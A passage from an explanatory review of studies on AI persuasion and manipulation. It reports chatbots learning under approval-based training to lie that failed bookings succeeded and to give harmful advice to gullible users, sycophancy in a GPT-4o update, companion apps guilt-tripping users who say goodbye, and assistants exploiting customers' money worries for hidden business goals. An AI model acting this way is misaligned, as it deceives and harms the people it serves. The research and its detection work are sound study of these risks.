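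Each extra claim adds less persuasion, however, so a chatbot's first ten claims probably persuade much more than its last ten. The slowed systems made about two-thirds fewer claims but lost less than a third of their persuasive effect. That is a loss of about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the Science study.

Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were, each by about 12 points out of 100. But they felt less understood as well, by 7 points, and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6. A 55-word reply has less room to acknowledge someone's worry before answering it, and a minute and a half is a long time to wait for a message. The experiment can't rule out that some of the lost persuasion came from these changes.

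It is also unclear why a larger number of claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to that person. If the third is right, a chatbot could persuade someone without ever knowing which argument worked. A canvasser with time for one argument about a wind farm has to work out whether the resident cares about the cost or the birds, whereas a chatbot can cover both, along with noise, jobs and house prices.

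People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

Hardly anyone can check 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes, which complicates the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. If people are responding to the number of claims, the process looks less rational than it would from any single message.

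### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain what donations achieve in practice.

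People who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more than a control group that chatted about something non-political, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who did gave larger amounts.

The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, since street and doorstep fundraising relies on talking to people in person. People also give away a pound they have just received from a researcher more readily than they commit to a monthly direct debit. Within those limits, the study is strong evidence that AI can outdo professionals at getting people to act as well as at changing their opinions.

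### How long the effects last

All the figures so far describe people within minutes of a conversation. Several of the studies contacted participants again later:

| Study | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Science study, GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| US election study | About a month | Roughly a third of the effect |
| Expert study, AI | Median of 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
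| Expert study, humans | Median of 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points (not significant) |
| Donation experiment | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The ten-month follow-up in September 2026 reached 2,782 people, about two-thirds of those in the opinion experiments. The true remaining effect of AI could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders, so its influence didn't fade faster than theirs. This is a little surprising, because psychologists expect opinions formed with little scrutiny to be less stable, and the AI's long, rapid messages left little time for scrutiny.

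The lasting effect also makes it less likely that people changed their ratings out of politeness, since politeness should matter less in a survey many months later.

Even so, about 85% of the effect had disappeared. A single conversation the week before an election could matter much more than the same conversation the previous winter. The follow-up doesn't show what happens to people who talk to the same chatbot every day, and repeated conversations might maintain or even increase the effect.

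### More claims or a better understanding

The amount of information a chatbot provides currently explains more of its influence on policy opinions than any ability to read the person. Chatbots were more persuasive when instructed to use facts, and in Poland, banning facts removed most of their effect. Giving them personal information about the user added less than half a point. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers made it write less without changing its access to the other person's messages.

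Responding to people may still make a chatbot more persuasive. Conversation beat the fixed message by about three points, and the reward model's gains seem too large for a handful of extra claims to explain. The experiments did not include the most direct test, in which one group would talk to a chatbot and each person in a second group would read the messages it had written to someone in the first. Both groups would get the same claims, but only the first would get answers to their own objections. *Digital Chameleons* used a similar method, in which some listeners saw a character replay head movements copied from somebody else.

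Claim density also explains people's actions much less well than their opinions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effects on opinion and on signing were almost unrelated. Versions of the chatbot that participants rated as teaching them more also changed more opinions, with correlations of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, but the correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the first experiment, instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue increased support for the petition nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but increased signatures by about the same amount.

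This is a problem for the claim-density explanation if the aim is to predict behaviour. But the result doesn't favour the rival explanation either, because the researchers didn't vary how much the chatbots knew about people or whether they could respond to them. The eight strategies in the second experiment, which ranged from stirring up anger to making a plan, raised signatures by fairly similar amounts, but their effects on support for the petition varied more than tenfold.

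Most of the rise in signatures may therefore come from something the strategies had in common, such as several minutes of encouragement just before the chance to sign. No group read a leaflet in favour of the petition, so the experiments can't show whether a conversation is needed to get people to act. Similarly, the donation study didn't include a slowed-down AI, so the canvassers may have lost for a different reason than the debaters did.

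## Companion apps that respond when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their companies gain when people stay longer. A typed goodbye is an unusually useful cue for these companies because it shows that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the share passed 50% in some of the longest.

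### Farewells in six apps

The researchers then audited six apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the companions' replies. They describe the 1,200 exchanges as "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

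De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people in the chat by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Everyone then had to send a goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. They could leave at once or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

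| Reply to the goodbye | Example from the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time in the chat afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | A neutral or friendly sign-off | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
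| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

### Why people stayed

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The hint about "one more thing" worked best. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell, and stayed an extra 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe the rise in messages as an increase of up to 14 times, but the multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone answers a plain farewell.

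A plain farewell also closes the conversation, while most of the manipulative replies invite an answer. A friendly question without pressure, such as "Will you be back tomorrow?", might also have produced a few more messages. The experiment didn't include one, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of leaving the conversation open.

The hint worked by making people curious, according to a statistical analysis of the emotions they reported afterwards. Those who stayed did not enjoy the conversation more. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not how long they stayed, perhaps because angry users sent a quick complaint and left. Guilt explained neither result, although a single conversation with an unfamiliar companion, Jessie, is a poor test of guilt.

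The transcripts fit this account. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. Others were less polite, and one told the needy version, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

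A further experiment with 1,160 people compared 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. The hint about "one more thing" worked equally well after both, so it didn't depend on building a relationship or learning about the user. It needed only a goodbye as the cue and one prewritten sentence, which makes it a much simpler mechanism than Rosenberg's feedback loop.

Neediness and restraint made people more inclined to quit the app and more likely to think that the company deserved to be sued. The hint did not significantly raise either rating, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints would therefore have good reason to use it. However, these ratings came from people reading about a fictional app, and users who are attached to a companion might react differently.

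### Farewells outside the experiments

Actual users describe similar behaviour. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another tried to break up with a companion on Character.AI, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She said this left her afraid to try an AI relationship again.

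The interviews covered only sixteen people, recruited largely through online communities, so they can't show how common this is. Responsibility is also harder to assign because another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. De Freitas and colleagues likewise couldn't tell whether the companies had instructed their models to write manipulative farewells or the models had done so without being told to.

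Other features are clearly the companies' own work. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded and annotated every screen they visited in five popular companion apps. All five had substantial "dark patterns", interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, the app suggests talking to similar characters, so the suggestion reaches people who leave without saying goodbye. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. These features don't require a language model.

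### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Psychologists look for several signs of attachment, including distress at separation and turning to someone for comfort. Staying in a chat for an extra minute is not enough to show it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, De Freitas argues that users of AI companions do show these signs, though one of the studies behind this claim involved only 14 Replika users.

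AISI and the University of Oxford ran a much larger test, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed their emotions and personal lives, and others discussed politics. Half of the participants had a chatbot that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations.

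The researchers also varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. As a language model processes text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that separated warm, personal replies from cold, formal ones. They then added a multiple of it while the model, Llama 3.1 70B, was running:

new internal state = original internal state + λ × steering vector

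At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though it cared about the relationship. At λ = −1 it was impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. People couldn't easily override these settings by asking the model to act differently, as they often can when a written instruction sets its personality.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

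| Rating | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Little change in the gap |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for both, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for both, faster with relationship-seeking versions |

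People also became more interested in AI companionship. By the end of the study, those who used a relationship-seeking model rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who used a relationship-avoiding one, after adjusting for their initial answers. But relationship-seeking models did not measurably improve users' emotional health or social lives.

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an activity, and "wanting", the drive to continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play after it stops being fun. In the study, the relationship-seeking chatbots became less engaging while people grew sadder about parting from them. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen (2025) describes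 this as an addiction-like pattern. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, since severe addiction means continuing despite harm. They suggest that heavy use may instead take time away from healthier activities.

Part of this may have less worrying explanations. The relationship-seeking models became only about three points less engaging over the month, and novelty wears off in healthy friendships too. The study measured sadness with a single question, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. They were also about to lose a daily routine that paid £12 an hour, which might explain why sadness rose even among people talking to the coldest models.

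Everyone had the same routine and pay, so these can't explain why people with relationship-seeking models were sadder throughout. The experiment is good evidence that a warmer chatbot creates stronger attachment. It is weaker evidence that this attachment grows faster, because the difference in growth was only just statistically significant.

The researchers also classified 23% of people as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their wanting rose. They counted any fall or rise, however small, so 25% of people would have been in this group if a coin toss had decided the direction of each trend. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern.

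At the end, people could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. Politeness may account for some of this, as it did with Jessie. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate group that had used the chatbot only once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups.

As with the political chatbots, information about the user added surprisingly little. People noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this didn't make it more engaging or likeable. Even without memory, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised than the others, apparently because a warm manner gave the impression that the chatbot knew them.

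### How training on approval can produce manipulation

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Developers often train a model to produce more of the kinds of reply that are rated highly. If the ratings come from users, the model learns whatever gets a thumbs-up, much as a bandit algorithm learns which messages get people walking. Users usually approve of honest help, but some also approve of flattery or a convenient lie.

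Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether they should start taking a drug again. Of these, 98 would approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time. The other two would approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The expected number of thumbs-up is:

| What the chatbot does | From the 98 | From the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
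| Encourages everyone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Encourages only the two | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

A model gets the most approval by being honest with almost everyone and harming the two people who are easiest to influence. To do this, it has to recognise them from what they write.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that models can learn this strategy. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated each conversation positively or negatively. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what was rated positively and less of what was rated negatively, and repeated the process several times.

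In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. In another scenario, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or violence. When the simulated users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful advice. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use the descriptions to identify whom it could safely mislead, giving those users harmful advice and the rest appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

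Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem, because the model behaved normally with most people. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

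All of these users were simulated, and the researchers had programmed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such people exist, but not how common they are. Real people do sometimes approve of advice that later harms them, and a rating given right after a conversation can't reflect that harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder form of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

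The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

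OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI added new instructions to the model on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when users' ratings were good.

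The month-long study by Kirk and colleagues suggests why a brief trial can mislead. After one conversation, a relationship-seeking model had an 11-point advantage in users' ratings for engagement, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth conversation. The study also found that increasing the relationship-seeking setting made the model much more sycophantic. A company that chose between models on first impressions could unintentionally end up with one that was clingier and less honest.

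OpenAI didn't report that the update had targeted vulnerable people. Sycophancy is not always manipulation, since a chatbot that agrees with a bad plan may not be steering the user towards anything. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, sycophancy becomes manipulation when it exploits the user's wish for approval in a way that damages their judgement, whether or not anyone intended this.

### Lawsuits against Character.AI

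Courts have not yet decided how far a company is responsible for such behaviour. In late 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, alleging that the platform had sexually and emotionally abused her son and caused his death. Several other families also sued, and the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount (Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). The settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations were true.

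Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Legal fees contributed, but Dupré reports that the company was also not earning enough to cover its running costs, so the bankruptcy should not be taken as a judgment on its design. Two days later, in a notice to the bankruptcy court about the company's possible sale, state attorneys general alleged that it had marketed its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

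The farewell audit independently found that 53 of Character.AI's 200 replies were manipulative. But those conversations lasted only a few messages and used a simulated user, so they can't show what the chatbots said to any of these children or whether it contributed to a death.

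## Advisers and shopping assistants with a hidden goal

Users of a companion app can easily guess that the company wants them to keep chatting. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund has less reason to be suspicious, because the chatbot seems to be helping them find the right answer. But the airline can give it another goal, such as promoting vouchers, by adding one sentence to instructions the customer never sees. To measure the effect of that sentence, researchers first need to know how chatbots behave without it.

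### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 popular Reddit posts about mental health, politics, marketing and general knowledge into opening questions for simulated conversations with five language models. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative, enthusiastic or easily offended. The five models were not instructed to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique.

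This is weak evidence about manipulation, because the list of 40 techniques is very broad. The most common, "logical appeal", appeared in 68.9% of replies, and one of the researchers' examples of it is an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. Encouragement also counts as a technique, as does asking a smoker what has made them think about quitting. By this standard, most helpful answers would probably count as persuasion. The labels are also rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them, and in a test only 58% of its labels matched those of human experts.

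By the same method, 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts contained a technique. The commenters told personal stories and appealed to negative emotions more often than the chatbots did, and made far fewer logical appeals. But a Reddit comment can be a single line, which leaves less room for any technique than a chatbot's usual few paragraphs.

The models' tactics varied with the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, while logical appeal was the most common technique for the other three topics. The user's style made much less difference. Users who vented got more encouragement and those who told anecdotes got more compliments, but logical appeal was still the most common technique for all 15 styles.

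These models therefore adapted more to the subject than to the user's behaviour, which doesn't fit Rosenberg's feedback loop. But a count of persuasion techniques can miss some kinds of adaptation. A reply that answers the user's objection and one that ignores it could both count as logical appeals. The simulated users may also have given the models less to respond to than real people would.

Poungpeth and colleagues ran the same conversations with the models instructed to be persuasive. Logical appeals became somewhat more common. The largest drop was in prompts for the user to reflect, which fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%.

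### Advisers that promote the worse option

An instruction to persuade matters more when the adviser's aim conflicts with the user's. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people, who discussed financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. Each person talked to one of three AI advisers. The first tried to help them. The second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a worse option. The third had the same hidden aim and could choose between established psychological tactics as the conversation developed.

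For financial decisions, the odds that people would rate the worse option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the second adviser as with the helpful one, and 7.96 times as high with the third. For emotional decisions, they were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high. If 20 in 100 people would prefer the worse option after talking to the helpful adviser, the financial results imply that 57 would after talking to the second adviser and 67 after talking to the third. People still rated the manipulative advisers as helpful, according to a summary of the study by Jiang and colleagues.

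Being able to choose between psychological tactics gave the AI no clear advantage overall, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a moderate one. A hidden aim was evidently enough to sway participants without those tactics. Sabour and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary because the decisions were hypothetical and participants lost nothing by agreeing with a bad adviser.

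In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used real payments and a choice with a provably right answer. Investors put the same amount, up to 100 units, into one of two funds in each of six rounds. Both funds tracked the same invented market index, so only their fees differed. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

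For someone who invests 50 units a round, Fund A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units and Fund B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. The market multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so Fund A pays more whatever happens to prices. For someone who invests 90 units, Fund B always pays more, because it leaves 81.5 units and Fund A leaves 80.1.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors talked to a chatbot running GPT-5 mini, or to another participant who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. A random draw decided which fund the adviser promoted.

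| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The same chatbot could therefore prevent mistakes or cause them, depending on its instructions. GPT-5 mini picked the better fund in 99% of tests when the researchers asked it directly, so its bad advice wasn't due to an inability to compare the fees. It could also give that advice without making false claims, because each fund charged less than the other on one fee.

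Presenting the chatbot as the bank's made no significant difference, even though investors knew that the bank could gain from their choice. However, they didn't know which fund would earn it the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased, and in half the cases it was good.

The experiment involved small amounts of real money. Under its payment formula, someone who invested 50 units a round would lose about 3 pence on average by picking the worse fund. Many investors may have reasonably decided that checking the sums wasn't worth the effort. People choosing a pension might be more careful, although they would also have more fees to compare.

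It is unclear why the chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers. Both exchanged similar numbers of messages and made similar arguments. The chatbot wrote more, but features such as length explained little of the difference. Scores for how persuasive each conversation was explained more, but they came from GPT-5 mini, the same model that wrote the chatbot's messages. In a smaller test with 200 professional financial advisers, the chatbot was still more persuasive, but by a smaller margin.

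### Sponsored books

A shopping assistant usually has thousands of products to choose from, and many customers have only a vague idea of what they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this situation by asking 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

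Software randomly picked a fifth of the books participants saw and designated them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which recommended books in a row of pictures and descriptions.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
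| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would give about 20% in the middle column. The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias. The main problem was that people didn't notice the bias. When the chatbot promoted books without a label, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, but those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly.

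The conversation itself had little effect on sales of sponsored books. Putting them first in a chat had about the same small effect as putting them first on a search page. Telling the model to promote them increased sales by a large amount, and the five models didn't differ significantly in how well they promoted the books.

To do this, the models mostly gave customers an uneven comparison. They wrote 67 more words on average about each sponsored book than about each of the others, which they also described flatly or with added caveats. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models did more of this, and disparaging the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored book. Personalised descriptions also predicted success, though less strongly. These are only associations, because the models chose their own tactics and may have chosen differently with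 customers who were easier to persuade.

As in the political experiments, the amount of information seems to matter, but a shopping assistant can also give very little information about the alternatives. When the models had to hide their aim, sponsored books got only 29 extra words and fewer people chose them. Differences in language, mainly length, statistically accounted for 74% of the gap between the open and hidden versions. But the descriptions of sponsored books were less analytical in style than the others, unlike the dense factual arguments that worked best in politics.

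The label and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people, so the comparison is less reliable than one between groups assigned at the same time.

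It is hard to say whether the customers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the rate did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But most people in every group gave up their book for $1 when the average title cost $7.40, so few can have felt strongly about their choice.

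When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept the book they had chosen fell by about five percentage points in the three versions with a persuasive chatbot, but barely changed among people who had used the search page. Some people evidently liked their choice less once they knew how the chatbot had influenced it. Real sponsors don't choose products at random, and the fund experiment suggests that a chatbot can promote an inferior product just as effectively.

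### Customers who mention money or distress

People often explain their circumstances when they ask for advice, and an assistant with a hidden goal may use this information against them. Jiang and colleagues showed this with customers who were short of money. Their full study covered 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options.

The researchers first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the scenario only if the answers were consistent. They then made the other option the business's goal. In one scenario, an airline passenger had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher to a passenger who was short of money, and gave that as the reason.

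Fourteen of the 15 models pursued such goals. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that promoted the business's option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. Google's Gemini models complied in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which complied in at most 2.1% of replies under any version of the instructions.

An assistant that promotes vouchers to everyone isn't necessarily targeting vulnerable people. To isolate targeting, the researchers used the matched messages described earlier, in which one customer was short of money and the other wasn't. They counted how often the reply used the customer's financial situation to pressure them. If the hidden goal raised this from 2% to 28% of replies to the first customer, and from 2% to 18% for the second, the targeting effect would be (28 − 2) − (18 − 2) = 10 percentage points.

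In the open-source models, the actual effect was about this size for money worries and 6.7 points for distress. Having nobody to talk to had no effect, and the models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than those who had it. When the instructions offered the assistant points for success and told it to consider what the customer wanted and feared, the effects grew to 15.8 points for money worries and 11.6 points for distress.

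The models also used different tactics for each situation:

| What the customer disclosed | Most common ways of exploiting it |
|---|---|
| Anxiety | Promising emotional relief (about 70% of exploitative sentences) |
| Lack of money | Presenting the cost as a saving or an investment (72–77%) |
| Lack of knowledge | Flattery, and appeals to authority or to what others do |
| Nobody to talk to | Offering to be someone the customer can rely on (44–46%) |

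This looks like much more adaptation than Poungpeth and colleagues found, perhaps partly because customers revealed their circumstances instead of just replying in a different style. But some of the pattern arises because the researchers included only sentences that used the customer's situation to pressure them, and a sentence that exploits money worries is bound to mention money. The comparison between matched messages is better evidence that the assistants responded to the vulnerability.

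Assistants don't necessarily exploit vulnerable customers more. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers less when they were short of money, with a targeting effect of -6.7 points. In one conversation, it advised such a customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

### Detecting exploitation in a transcript

Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect this behaviour without access to the assistant's instructions. They trained software on labelled replies to distinguish promotion that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary salesmanship. The software was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models asked to make the same judgement without this training averaged 62% at best.

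Proving that the business had set the goal was harder, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When commercial models were told to hide the goal, a detector ranked a reply from an assistant with a goal above one from an assistant without a goal 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Two human reviewers did little better on a small sample, with 56% and 66% of their answers correct. After training on examples of hidden goals, the detector ranked the replies correctly 84% of the time.

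An auditor might therefore be able to show that a reply was exploitative, but not that the company had asked for it. Each test conversation also contained only one reply, while real customer service conversations are usually longer.

### Google DeepMind's study in three countries

To test whether manipulative tactics make a hidden goal more effective, researchers have to vary the tactics while keeping the goal the same. Akbulut and colleagues did this in their study of 10,101 people, which compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to static cards that favoured the same side. They gave the chatbot a covert goal in both main conditions. In the "explicit" condition they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the "non-explicit" condition they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

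Participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after using the chatbot. The researchers recorded whether people who began on the other side switched to the chatbot's side, and whether people who were neutral or already agreed moved further in its direction.

Each topic also had two tests of behaviour. People who had discussed a policy could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group. In the finance studies, people split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to consult a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their split. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

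| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | Only the explicit chatbot beat the cards |
| Strengthened a view | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the explicit one did best | The non-explicit chatbot did worse than the cards |
| Agreed to act | Both chatbots beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
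| Committed money | No significant difference | Both chatbots beat the cards | No significant difference |

The chatbots were clearly better than the cards at getting people to commit money only in the finance studies. On policy, they got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not more to donate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may help people engage with technical details, which would matter most in finance. On health, participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

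Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act or commit money on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their views. The comparison pooled the conditions instead of subtracting the card readers' results, so it doesn't show that AI has more influence on people in India. Indian participants might have been more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read.

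### Why manipulative tactics did not predict success

One likely reason the explicit instructions didn't change significantly more minds on policy is that some tactics were linked to more belief change and others to less. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to change their views in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to when the chatbot disparaged an opposing group or made them doubt their surroundings, such as the information available to them. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. The total count of these tactics could therefore rise a lot without the conversation becoming more persuasive.

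The associations don't show what effect each tactic had, though. The chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make these appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little.

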